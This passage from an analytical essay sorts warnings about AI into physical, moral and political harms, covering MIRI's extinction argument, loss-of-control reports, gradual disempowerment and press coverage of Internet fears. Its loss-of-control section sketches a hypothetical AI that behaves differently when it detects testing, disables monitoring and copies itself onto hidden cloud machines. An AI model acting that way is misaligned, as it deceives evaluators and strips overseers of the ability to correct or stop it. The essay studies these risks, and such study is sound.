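MIRI describes three ways the deaths could happen. The system might take the air, water, sunlight and land that people live on, because these are useful for almost anything. It might kill people to stop them from interfering or building a rival superintelligence. It might also kill them by accident, if rapidly multiplying factories gave off enough heat and waste to make the Earth uninhabitable, which MIRI thinks could take only a few months. MIRI compares all this to the way builders destroy crabgrass on a construction site without any ill will towards it.

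Much of the argument depends on the third link, which MIRI supports with an analogy from evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but it did not give them the goal of doing so. It gave them other desires, such as a liking for sweet and fatty food, which led to good nutrition before junk food existed. Training might likewise produce goals that match the developers' wishes in familiar conditions but depart from them in new ones. Testing would not necessarily reveal the difference. MIRI argues that an employer cannot learn whether a candidate would abuse great power by watching the candidate play a board game, and that developers cannot give a superintelligence a real chance to seize power as a test.

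MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at more than 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. For the chance to be that high, each of the six links must be very likely. Someone who gives each link an 80% chance, supposing that the earlier ones hold, gets a total of about 26%, which would still be alarming for any other technology. The reviewer for Lawfare considered the book's thesis unproven because it leaves three questions open: how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether a system with the wrong ones could overthrow humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The third matters because people may learn a good deal from weaker systems or use them for protection.

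Even someone who accepts the first five links can doubt the sixth. Keeping people alive might take only a tiny share of the resources available to a superintelligent system, so a slight concern for them might be enough to save them. But a system with no such concern would have no reason to give up even that share. In an online supplement to the book, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call death for everyone overwhelmingly more likely than survival. They add that the book's title does not express complete certainty, and compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is raising a vial of poison.

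These disputes are all about whether the physical harm would happen. None of the six links depends on AI being wicked, or on people having grown lazy or irreligious. Calo supposed that some of the 2023 signatories imagined an AI becoming conscious and deliberately exterminating humankind. MIRI's argument doesn't require an AI to be conscious or to hate people, so doubts about machine consciousness do not refute it.

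### Nobody on the hill

Extinction is the most extreme case of a harm that reaches everyone. Curran's wealthier families could escape the flood by living on the hill, but wealth would not protect anyone from extinction. MIRI argues that it also does not matter whether a company or an army builds superintelligence, or whether the builders live in a democracy or a dictatorship, because they die with everyone else. Beck's remark that perpetrator and victim eventually become identical would then be literally true of AI companies.

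This differs from the usual moral panic, in which people fear a group they do not belong to. An American who expects a rival country to misuse AI can blame outsiders. But if that person believes MIRI's warnings, an American laboratory is just as dangerous as a foreign one, and beating the rival offers no protection.

However, extinction would kill everyone by definition, which is not evidence that it is likely. The universality also disappears if anyone survives. If an AI system wrecked farming and power supplies and killed 99% of people, the survivors would probably include many who had shelters, stored food or land in a remote place, and Curran's account of class would apply again. The deaths of billions of people would be only slightly less terrible than extinction, but those who warn that AI could cause them cannot also claim that no class or country would escape.

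Nielsen's emphasis on power also changes the answer to who is at risk. If a superintelligence does what its owners ask, they may be much safer than other people, at least until someone else has one too. People who warn of an existential risk from AI can therefore disagree about whether its makers would be among the first or last victims.

### How people would lose the means to intervene

Loss of control is a condition that may or may not lead to people being harmed. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Their assessment, to which more than 100 experts contributed, is much more cautious than MIRI's. It reports that some experts find outcomes as severe as extinction plausible, while others think AI will never have the necessary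 capabilities or that monitoring will catch the danger in time. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) concludes that loss-of-control scenarios have weak plausibility.

According to Bengio and colleagues, loss of control requires three things at once. An AI system must have capabilities that could undermine human control, such as carrying out long plans, deceiving people, evading monitoring and copying itself to other computers. It must also tend to use them that way, and people must deploy it somewhere that gives it the opportunity.

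The tendency could come from a person who tells the system to escape control, but it could also arise in training. Developers may reward something that only approximates what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at giving correct ones. A system may also learn the wrong lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent went past it to the old location.

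An agent's failure can be harmless, like missing a coin, or dangerous, depending on where the agent is deployed. Bengio and colleagues ask how critical the surrounding systems are, what resources the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. A chatbot that answers customers' questions has few opportunities to copy itself, while an AI system that manages cloud computers has many more because it can obtain new machines to run on.

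Together, the conditions could lead to a sequence like this. A company trains an AI system with rewards that do not quite match its intentions. The system learns to behave differently when it can tell it is being tested, so it passes. The company then gives it access to cloud computers and permission to act without asking. When the operators notice something wrong and try to stop the system, they find that it has disabled the monitoring and that copies of it are running on machines they cannot locate. They could shut down a large part of the network, but hospitals and banks use it too.

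Nobody has died at this point in the sequence. Aviation offers a useful parallel. In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) looked for definitions of loss of control in other industries and found that in aviation it can mean that an aircraft has deviated from its intended flight path. The pilots may recover or crash, and the passengers have good reason to be frightened before anyone knows which.

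Definitions of loss of control over AI differ on whether they require harm, so two people could watch the same incident and disagree about whether it was a loss of control. Stix and colleagues quote a definition from RAND, an American research organisation, that includes "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences", while others mention only that AI has escaped control and that there is no clear way to regain it. Stix and colleagues propose three degrees. Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can contain it fairly easily. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. Strict loss of control is as severe and permanent as possible, as in human extinction.

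Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, notes that a permanent loss of control will not always result in extinction or catastrophe. He still expects a poor future that lasts indefinitely, possibly one in which people are completely marginalised.

Who is at risk from a loss of control depends on where the AI system operates. If it controls one company's trading accounts, the company and its customers may lose money. If it controls a national grid, the whole country is at risk, and people on life support at home are in more danger than people with a generator. Loss of control does not necessarily affect everyone, so a warning that it would has to describe how the harm would spread.

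### If control is gone and nobody is hurt

Suppose AI systems run a country's power stations, hospitals and courts, and nobody can correct them or switch them off. For a year, the power stays on, patients recover and the courts reach sensible verdicts. Someone who had warned of disaster would have to say what, if anything, was still wrong.

One remaining problem with losing control of an AI that has behaved well is that it might behave differently next year. People in an aircraft with locked controls are in danger even while it flies level, because nobody could act if it began to descend. This worry is about bodily harm and does not depend on unusual values. Evidence would reduce it somewhat, such as a long record of good behaviour or a convincing explanation of why that behaviour will continue.

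Even if people could be sure that machines they cannot overrule would treat them well forever, philosophers in the republican tradition of thought about freedom (unrelated to the American party) would still object. They hold that people are unfree whenever somebody else has the power to interfere in their choices at will, even if that power is never used. By this standard, a pet with a kind owner is not free, and neither are citizens who live comfortably under such machines.

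A listener who cares about health and comfort but not about self-rule would see no damage here. By the values question, what remains is a moral-order threat, because it concerns people's standing and way of life. That is no reason to dismiss it, since many people have risked their lives for self-government. But justifying the worry requires defending the value of self-government, and no safety record can settle whether the worry is justified.

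A warning about loss of control may express a fear of physical harm, an objection to losing freedom, or both. Many people who give such warnings probably feel both and have never needed to separate them. An engineer who responds with evidence that the systems are reliable addresses only the fear of physical harm.

The scenario also leaves out how people lost control. Bengio and colleagues focus on AI systems that actively undermine human control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes cases in which people passively give up control. These cases overlap with disempowerment, where the moral and physical elements are harder to separate.

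### One warning, clause by clause

Warnings often put several kinds of damage into one sentence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, organised the *Statement on Superintelligence*, whose signatories oppose a rush to build such AI. More than 70,000 people signed. A short introduction explains why, and most of it divides easily into parts:

| Part of the warning | Kind of claim | Reason |
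|---|---|---|
| AI tools may bring "unprecedented health and prosperity" | Neither | It describes a benefit. |
| Many companies aim to build superintelligence "in the coming decade" | Neither | It describes plans, and harms nobody unless something else follows. |
| "human economic obsolescence" | Physical or moral | People who lose their wages may go hungry. People who keep an income may still lose the standing that work gave them. |
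| "disempowerment" | Moral, taken alone | The loss is one of influence, though people without influence may later be unable to protect themselves. |
| "losses of freedom, civil liberties" | Mostly moral | The harm depends largely on valuing liberty, although wrongful imprisonment also injures people. |
| "dignity" | Moral | Someone with a different idea of dignity may see no loss. |
| "control" | Moral, taken alone | It becomes physical if uncontrolled systems injure people. |
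| "national security risks" | Mostly physical | The phrase usually refers to attack, and one country may be in more danger than another. |
| "potential human extinction" | Physical | Everyone dies. |

Some of these labels are debatable. Someone who thinks a life without liberty is hardly a life will object to calling the loss of liberty a moral matter, and someone who takes "national security" to mean national prestige will class threats to it as moral rather than physical. Labeling the dangers is useful mainly because it makes such disagreements visible. The signatories call all the dangers "concerns", and a person could agree with the sentence because of any one of them.

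The list also gives some support to people who suspect a moral panic. A list that runs from dignity to extinction can make each item seem more serious, as the lists of social ills that included the Mods and Rockers did in 1964. Examining each item separately shows whether its seriousness depends on the others. In the case of dignity and extinction, neither concern depends on the other. Proof that superintelligence could never kill anyone, for example, would not weaken the worry about dignity.

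For the same reason, calling the whole sentence a moral panic because it mentions dignity does not address its last clause. The 2023 statement was easier to classify because its signatories named only one kind of damage.

### Is "the survival of humanity" a moral phrase?

A critic could reply that extinction belongs with the moral threats, because "humanity" can mean whatever people think makes them special as well as the species. Someone who fears for the survival of humanity may really fear that humans will lose their status as the cleverest beings on Earth, much as an old elite fears losing its status to newcomers.

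The wording of people's warnings is evidence for this. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems. The letter warned about "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" (quoted in Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026). None of those four verbs plainly means "kill", and people have also used "outnumber" and "replace" about immigrants.

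Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that many described AI in human terms and presented humans and machines as rivals. They trace this habit to Alan Turing's imitation game, a test of whether a machine could pass for a person in conversation. Their search terms included "rogue AI", which may have favoured papers with dramatic premises, but rivalry is clearly a common way to write about the subject. An article in the winter 2025 issue of New Humanist says that the need to prevent extinction looks like what psychologists call a sacred value, a commitment that people refuse to weigh against costs.

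Some distinguished people reject the value. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities*, another supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares quote Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which trains AI by reward. Sutton asked his listeners to imagine AI systems taking over and killing everyone, then wondered whether it would be so bad if humans were not the final form of intelligent life. He called the opposite assumption "kind of arrogant". Yudkowsky and Soares also cite a report that Google co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" for siding with humans against digital life.

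Death is a harm under nearly every moral code, and extinction, as these warnings describe it, involves eight billion deaths. Sutton's question is compatible with this, because he supposed that the machines kill people and asked whether the outcome might be acceptable anyway. Someone can welcome the replacement of humans by machines and still admit that the people killed along the way were harmed, just as someone can think a war was worth fighting and agree that it harmed the soldiers who died in it.

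Warnings of extinction describe both the killing of people and the end of the species, which can be considered separately. If everyone alive today lived to a comfortable old age and nobody chose to have children, humanity would end without anyone being killed. People who found this tragic would be mourning something they value, such as a culture, a line of descendants or the place of humans in the universe, and others might not share their grief. If a machine killed everybody over thirty, almost nobody would be consoled by the survival of the species. Anxiety about human status could explain much of the grief over a childless end, but it cannot explain the reaction to the killings.

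Warnings of extinction from AI are mostly about killing. Yudkowsky and Soares write that people commonly just don't want a rogue superintelligence to kill them, their families or their friends. The two are also poor examples of human supremacists, since they think humanity should build superintelligence someday, care about the welfare of minds that run on transistors, and call a world locked forever into twenty-first-century human values dystopian. They also fear that the machines would fill the galaxy with something lifeless and pointless, but whether that matters to a listener depends on the listener's values. A reader who doesn't care what happens to distant galaxies still has to answer the six links.

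New Humanist's point about sacred values concerns the fervour with which people respond to a danger, which is a poor guide to whether the danger is to bodies or to values. A parent may refuse to trade a child's safety for anything, and may therefore support foolish laws, but a speeding car is still a physical danger. Such fervour is a reason to examine what someone proposes to do about a danger.

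The objection is stronger against people who would still be worried about AI if it were safe. To identify them, one can ask people who warn about AI to imagine machines that surpass humans at everything and never hurt anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares look forward to something like this, if humanity takes enough time to get there. Someone who finds it as frightening as dangerous AI was worried, at least in part, about being outnumbered, outsmarted and made obsolete.

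## What warnings of human disempowerment describe

Warnings of human disempowerment are hard to classify as threats of physical harm or threats to moral order, because machines could make people obsolete without hurting them. The loss of influence might end in hunger, or in an easy life that some people would find degrading and others would enjoy.

The best-known warning of human disempowerment is *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). By October 2026 the idea had reached mainstream news. In CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, one researcher called it "a civilization-scale problem".

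### Why institutions treat people well

The argument begins with why large institutions serve ordinary people. Some of the reasons are explicit, such as citizens' votes and customers' choices about what to buy. Others are implicit. An employer needs workers who are healthy and willing enough to turn up, and a government that depends on their taxes has a reason to care whether they prosper. Jan Kulveit's essay *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* argues that economies and states serve people mainly because they need them, and so will probably serve them less well once AI can do the thinking.

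In the economy, AI would replace people through ordinary competition. A shipping company might replace its dispatchers because a rival has done so and cut its prices, and nobody at the company needs to wish the dispatchers harm. As this happens in other trades, wages would make up less of national income, and people who live on wages would have less to spend. Businesses would then earn more from selling to each other, to governments and to AI systems than to households.

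Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. A government that taxed data centres, policed the streets with machines and ran its offices with AI would have much less to fear from their refusal. In an online discussion on *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, one commenter argued that rulers began to treat the masses well when firearms made mass armies worthwhile, so the power to fight matters more than the power to work. Kulveit replied that one kind of power can be used to gain another, since a state that does not depend on taxes can hire mercenaries. He added that modern armies could already put down far more unrest than they do, but economic power and culture hold them back.

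Culture depends on people in a different way, because a song, a religion or a way of raising children lasts only if people keep taking it up. A practice that badly harms its followers tends to lose them and die out. AI systems can already write songs and recommend them. If AI systems also became much of the audience, ideas could spread whether or not they benefited people.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, uses "disempowerment" in a narrower sense. It examines situational disempowerment, in which relying on a chatbot leaves someone with, for example, a distorted picture of reality or value judgements that are not really their own. Deference alone does not count, so a driver who lets a chatbot choose their tyres has probably not been disempowered. Kulveit and colleagues mean something more permanent, in which people have fewer and fewer ways to affect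 the institutions around them.

Countries that depend on oil offer some evidence for the argument. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, compares a government funded by AI with those of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, which get most of their income from oil and so have less reason to look after their citizens. But the paper wrongly claims that most people in these countries live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia and Oman are fairly rich, and their governments have spent oil money on salaries, subsidies and hospitals while giving citizens little say. A government that does not need its people's work may therefore still provide for them while denying them power.

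Usefulness cannot be the whole explanation in democracies either. Governments pay for the care of pensioners and of severely disabled people who will never have a job. But workers and voters fund most of this care, and they have disabled relatives and expect to grow old themselves. Kulveit and colleagues predict a world in which hardly anyone has a worker's leverage, which no country has ever experienced.

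### How one loss leads to another

An obvious remedy is to use one institution to correct another. For example, if AI takes people's jobs, the state can tax AI's owners and share out the money. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, proposes redistribution to people who lose their jobs to automation. For other kinds of disempowerment it recommends political remedies, since people will still be able to vote for representatives and regulate AI.

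Kulveit and colleagues doubt this because the three losses reinforce each other. Suppose a government proposes to tax AI companies and give every citizen an income. The companies pay for a campaign against the tax. Most voters get their news from AI systems that these companies run, and the finance ministry uses the same systems to forecast the tax's effects. The proposal fails without anyone cancelling an election or breaking a law, and its supporters have less money for the next campaign.

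*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar end state, in which people keep their voting rights and formal authority but actual power has moved elsewhere. Each time an institution bypasses human judgement, people lose some of the expertise and standing they would need to contest the next decision. This argument is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks the vote alone is enough protection, but it doesn't show that voters would fail to act early, while they still had that expertise and standing.

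The physical danger depends on how far the process goes. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people's share of wealth and power shrinks even if they live better than before, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Competition for resources could lead to absolute disempowerment. If a business can earn more by covering a field with servers than families will pay for the wheat grown there, the business gets the field and bread becomes more expensive. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a shorter route, in which companies use AI widely and people lose their jobs and can no longer afford what they need to survive.

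Economists' standard reply to fears of this kind is the principle, which David Ricardo showed two centuries ago, that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. People might therefore still find work beside superior machines, but the principle sets no minimum on what that work would pay. Roger Myerson, who won the Nobel prize in economics, points out in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that wages can end up lower even after an economy has adjusted to a new technology. He adds that the winners may gain more than the losers lose and still never compensate them.

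### Small harms and a blackout

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts decisive catastrophes, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, with accumulative ones. In the accumulative kind, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor.

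Her example is set in 2040. AI-made propaganda has damaged public debate so badly that people can hardly reason together. Criminals break into household devices and use networks of them to attack power grids. Governments watch everyone, and people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, while the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Governments considered a universal basic income, but political obstacles and companies' resistance to the necessary taxes left it too weak to help much.

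Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Billions of people lose electricity, financial markets collapse, and riots break out. AI systems in hospitals and communications, which had made only minor errors, begin to fail badly. People no longer trust the information they receive, so governments struggle to restore order or work together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

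Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, citing COVID-19 as a regional crisis that quickly became global. Her scenario clearly describes mass physical harm, but the claim that the collapse would be permanent has much less support. Although the pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread, most societies recovered from it.

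She mainly criticizes the habit of treating AI's social risks and its existential risks as separate subjects. Surveillance, for example, wrongs the people it targets and also destroys trust that a society would need in an emergency. Sorting the harms therefore requires distinguishing what is bad in itself from what is bad because of its later effects, and surveillance is bad in both ways.

### Sorting the harms

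Both accounts contain physical and moral harms, along with a loss of power that fits neither description well:

| Kind of harm | Kulveit and colleagues | Kasirzadeh |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | People cannot afford food, land or energy, or institutions neglect them. | Blackouts, failing hospitals, war and biological weapons. |
| Moral | Culture stops reflecting what people care about, and work no longer gives them a place in society. | People lose privacy and a shared public life. |
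| Political | People can no longer make companies or governments respond to them. | Manipulation and surveillance weaken democracy, and wealth gathers in a few hands. |

The moral harms may be severe. Myerson thinks that people evolved to find dignity in work like that which they grew up seeing respected elders do. When a whole community loses its jobs, its children may grow up without such examples. A generous income would keep them fed but would not replace the dignity Myerson describes. Someone who has never found dignity in work might be glad to take the money.

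An exchange in Kulveit's online discussion shows why it is useful to separate threats to moral order from threats of physical harm. Kulveit had attacked an essay from Mechanize, a company working to automate labour, that presented full automation as inevitable and desirable. Matthew Barnett, who co-wrote the essay, replied that he objects to AI systems seizing power by force, but thinks the result would probably be good or at least neutral if people handed over power peacefully, through law and trade. Another participant asked about AI systems that legally bought up farmland until many people could not provide for themselves. Barnett agreed that mass destitution and death would be bad, but said he thought them unlikely because automation would create so much wealth.

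Barnett's disagreement with Kulveit over the loss of influence is therefore about values, while his disagreement with the other participant over whether people might starve is about facts. He expects people to live on dividends, welfare, charity, help from relatives and jobs in which customers prefer a human, such as childcare. The other participant did not want more than 90% of humanity to depend on welfare or charity, because people would have lost their bargaining power. This worry is about whether the income would continue, so better estimates of how much wealth AI will create would not settle it.

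### Losing the means of self-defence

Suppose a landlord repairs the boiler promptly because the tenants can withhold their rent. The city then starts paying their rent directly to the landlord, whatever state the building is in. The flats are as warm as before, and the tenants' beliefs and customs are unchanged. But if the boiler fails, they have no way to make the landlord fix it.

Losing influence can expose people to physical harm, though it looked like a purely moral threat in the case of a country run by well-behaved machines. The tenants may have no interest in running a building, but they still need the power to withhold rent because it protects their health. The economist Amartya Sen made a similar case for democracy, arguing that no substantial famine had occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press because governments that face elections and newspapers have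 good reason to prevent one. Scholars dispute some of the cases, but people at risk of famine can value such a government even if they have no political ideals.

This loss does not fit obviously into either sociological model. In studies of moral panics, power mostly belongs to the people who raise or direct the alarm, such as magistrates and editors. A panic may also express a group's fear of losing status, but status differs from the ability to stop someone from cutting off your heating. Beck came closer late in *Risk Society*, where he described parliaments that have to justify technical changes companies and laboratories have already made. But his theory centres on hazards such as radiation and pesticides, and he treats lost political control mainly as a reason why people fail to prevent them.

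The loss of political power is therefore worth treating as a third kind of loss, because studying it requires different evidence. A researcher would ask whether a strike could still stop production, whether a government could survive without its citizens' taxes, and whether officials could refuse an unlawful order. Neither death rates nor surveys of what people value would answer these questions.

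Human disempowerment is not completely separate from the other two categories. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes a scale of human influence from 0, where people have no meaningful agency, to 1, where their influence is strong. Placing a society on the scale requires a judgement about which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count. The reasons for valuing political power also lead back to the other categories. If it matters because it protects people from harm, losing it is a step towards physical harm, and if it matters because self-government is good in itself, losing it is a moral loss. Loss of political power is therefore a category of its own, but the reasons it matters are not.

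People can also delegate decisions and still have power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online critique, argues that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that refusing to hand control to a well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake. This is a fair objection to treating every decision made by a machine as a loss of power. Patients often hand decisions to surgeons, but they can change surgeons, sue, or vote for different rules about surgery. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* therefore counts disempowerment as permanent only when people have lost meaningful influence and cannot realistically regain it.

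### Who loses influence first

Disempowerment would reach some people before others. Myerson divides workers into networkers, who could do their jobs over the internet during the COVID-19 pandemic, and caretakers, who had to be somewhere in person. Networkers receive text, data and images, apply what they know, and send out more of the same. Companies can train AI on records of that work, so AI could in principle replace any networker's job. Networkers such as analysts, who were safer during the pandemic, may therefore be more at risk from AI than caretakers such as nurses.

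This reverses the usual pattern, described by Beck's critics, in which poorer people meet a hazard first. Caretakers would not be safe for long, though, since displaced office workers would compete for their jobs. Myerson suggests that the growth of a literate middle class in the twentieth century may have helped democracy to spread. If AI replaces much of that class, large organisations could become larger and fewer people could direct them.

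Access to AI also matters. According to *Who's in Charge?*, people will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI systems working alone. A translator without a good assistant could therefore lose work to a translator who has one. Similarly, a government whose citizens lose their jobs to foreign AI may have no AI companies of its own to tax. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, smaller nations have to join the American or Chinese bloc or accept economic isolation.

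The owners of AI would gain power at first, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that owning capital would protect people indefinitely. Shares and land are worth something to their owners only while courts and police enforce ownership, and owners who leave every decision to AI may find it hard to tell whether anyone is still acting for them. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, gave historical examples in an interview with Robert Wiblin. The English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution but missed out on most of the new wealth. Kings who once held absolute power became figureheads.

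These examples support a narrower claim than Duvenaud needs. They show that owners can lose relative power, but not that they would go hungry. Aristocrats lost their dominance over generations, and many remained rich. Kings who became figureheads kept their palaces. The claim that everyone would be exposed therefore applies only to the end of a long process, and there is little evidence that the process would end that way. For years before then, the people who build and own AI could gain at others' expense.

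### The human person in a papal letter

Pope Leo XIV has also written in defence of humanity against dangers from AI. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), a formal letter of Catholic teaching, is about "safeguarding the human person in the time of Artificial Intelligence". He signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII wrote about industrial workers and their employers.

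"The human person" is a long-established term in Catholic teaching, which holds that every person has dignity because God created human beings in his image. This dignity does not depend on intelligence, health or earnings, so a machine that did all the world's work could not take it away, but people could use the machine in ways that violate it. The claim that AI threatens the human person in this sense is a moral one. No one can refute it with a wage forecast, though a non-believer may reject its religious foundation.

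Kulveit and colleagues also write about humanity and its future, but they predict that institutions will treat people worse once people stop being useful. If a country automated most of its work and its government still answered to its citizens ten years later, that could count as evidence against the prediction. Someone could find the prediction alarming without believing in God or human dignity, and a Catholic could find it unconvincing.

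The two claims can also support each other. If rulers believed that people's worth doesn't depend on their usefulness, they would have a reason to protect people even after the economic reasons were gone. Kulveit and colleagues would add that such beliefs survive through culture, one of the things they expect people to lose control of.

The papal claim is also partly about material survival, a long-standing concern of the tradition to which the new letter belongs. *Rerum Novarum* called for wages that a worker could live on. Vocabulary alone cannot show which kind of threat someone means, because "humanity", "dignity" and "control" appear in religious teaching, labour-market forecasts and warnings of extinction.

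### People who fight back

Both gradual accounts describe a society that slides towards disaster without much effective opposition. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues that this makes them less plausible, because they use only positive feedback, in which a change leads to more of the same. They leave out negative feedback, in which a change provokes something that limits it, as job losses might provoke a strike.

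Jedlička gives many examples of resistance to technology. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters demanded protective rules on the use of AI in 2023. He also mentions hunger strikes and attempts to sabotage AI by poisoning its training data. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may organise better than the Luddites could. He imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" whose livelihoods depend on the technology, opposed by groups of people who have lost jobs or autonomy to it. The loyalists could become something like folk devils, even though the grievance against them began with lost wages.

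Jedlička also doubts that the whole world would develop in the same way. The European Union has strong traditions of worker protection and market regulation, the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls the economy, and the United States has mostly relied on voluntary measures. Kulveit and colleagues warn of a global and permanent loss, which would require countries with very different institutions to reach the same outcome.

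Jedlička is right that Kasirzadeh gives little attention to resistance that succeeds, but the criticism is slightly unfair. Kasirzadeh's scenario includes protests, riots and wars, and her diagram of an accumulative catastrophe allows for temporary recoveries. Resistance in her account mostly makes things worse, however. When citizens object to surveillance, for instance, their governments increase it.

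Jedlička's own examples are less encouraging than they look. He concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The screenwriters were in a better position because they could withhold scripts that studios still needed. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, AI will gradually remove this kind of leverage. Resistance would then work best early, before most people had felt much harm, and a late revolt might fail. Jedlička accepts that the gradual scenarios could unfold for a long time before unrest interrupted them, and that some paths may still end in disempowerment.

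Before Jedlička's paper appeared, Kulveit had rejected technological determinism in his attack on the Mechanize essay. He complained that the essay denied human agency, and described a race between people who build technology for coordination and people who are trying to make human labour worthless. On this view, the slide happens if the first group loses. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that would monitor different parts of society and share warnings, much as financial regulators watch for a crisis. If it worked, this would be negative feedback. Both authors believe that people can change course, but they say more about what people should do than about what people are likely to do. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is more hopeful, and asks whether people could simply deal with the problems as they appear.

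Jedlička's critique gives reason to think a smooth, worldwide and permanent loss of influence is less likely, though nobody can say by how much. It doesn't change what people would lose. If strikes and elections are likely to protect workers' incomes, hunger is less likely, but it is still a physical harm. The critique also adds a physical danger, because a struggle between the supporters and opponents of AI could become violent.

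Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a point at which people react to the expected arrival of very powerful AI strongly enough to redirect its development. A warning that helped cause such a reaction might prevent the disaster it predicted, and people looking back could easily conclude that the fear had been excessive.

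## Case studies of fears about the Internet and AI

In the late 1990s British newspapers described the Internet as the basis of a more democratic society and as a danger to children, marriages and public order. Cavanagh used these fears to test Ungar's contrasts between moral panics and the risk society. Her study covers 1995 to 2000, though several of her quotations date from 2002 to 2004. She interprets selected articles without counting them, so she can show that features of moral panics and risk society alarms occur together, but not how often.

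### The Internet in the British press

The press worried most about pornography and paedophiles who might use the Internet to reach children. In 1998 and 1999 it also wrote a lot about Internet addiction. Other articles predicted that communities and couples would break up, or that criminals would go online to learn how to hot-wire cars and make bombs.

The newspapers blamed both a folk devil and a series of institutions, which Ungar had treated as separate patterns. Their folk devil was the paedophile lurking in a chatroom. But in August 1996, *The Observer*'s "Campaign to Clean Up the Internet" singled out a director of a company that sold Internet access and the provider of a service that, according to the newspaper, let suppliers of child pornography escape detection. *The Telegraph* complained that Holland and Sweden still allowed such material to circulate. Newspapers tended to portray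 the paedophile as ill rather than evil, which implied that someone else should have stopped him. Anger at the folk devil therefore added to anger at companies and governments.

Different groups also raised the alarm at different times. In the earliest stories, journalists often raised it themselves, as in a *Telegraph* feature called "An electronic sink of depravity", which was topical because the American politician Newt Gingrich had been praising the Internet's promise. Police and ministers then dominated the coverage until early 1997, as arrests for new kinds of Internet crime made news. Pressure groups became more prominent later. In the summer of 2000 the *News of the World* campaigned to name paedophiles, and members of the public formed groups to demand that the police reveal where convicted offenders lived. Research limited to a single year could therefore mislead, because officials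 led the alarm in 1996 but it was closer to a popular movement in 2000.

Cavanagh found the same mixture in what people claimed to know. The Church of England and a children's charity commented on the Internet alongside programmers and access companies, and moral authorities and technical experts often answered each other's questions. Statistics appeared next to lurid language. In 2003 *The Independent* reported research finding that one child in ten had met someone in person after first meeting them online, and that three-quarters of those children had gone without an adult. Cavanagh calls this sort of calculation a rhetorical strategy. It may have been, but an alarming figure can still be correct, and a parent could still want to know it.

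Cavanagh's findings on disproportion are the most relevant to AI. The newspapers treated the Internet's effects as always about to arrive. A *Guardian* headline from 1997, "Internet 'creating computer junkies'", suggested that a national addiction had begun unnoticed. People who went online and saw no such effects could not refute this, because the "real" Internet was still to come. Ungar had associated claims about the future with risk, but Cavanagh points out that Cohen's moral entrepreneurs made predictions too. Warnings about future AI are also hard to refute from everyday experience, because finding today's chatbots harmless reveals little about much more capable systems, but this is not a reason to believe the warnings.

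Cavanagh concludes that moral panic and risk are frames, meaning ways of presenting an anxiety, and that journalists can use both for the same story. One of her examples is a *Daily Mail* front page, headlined "Killed by the Internet", about a man who collected violent pornography and had strangled a woman. The crime was a moral outrage, but the newspaper attributed it to a change in technology. Cavanagh thinks that technical frames spread further and last longer than moral ones, partly because each remedy creates another worry. Parents who install filtering software, for example, discover how much pornography there is and then have to ask whether they should be spying on their children.

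Her conclusion is convincing as an account of newspapers, but it does not establish what caused the harm. An editor can present a murder as a technical problem, or a chemical leak as a sin, and the actual cause of the deaths remains the same.

### A panic led by the industry

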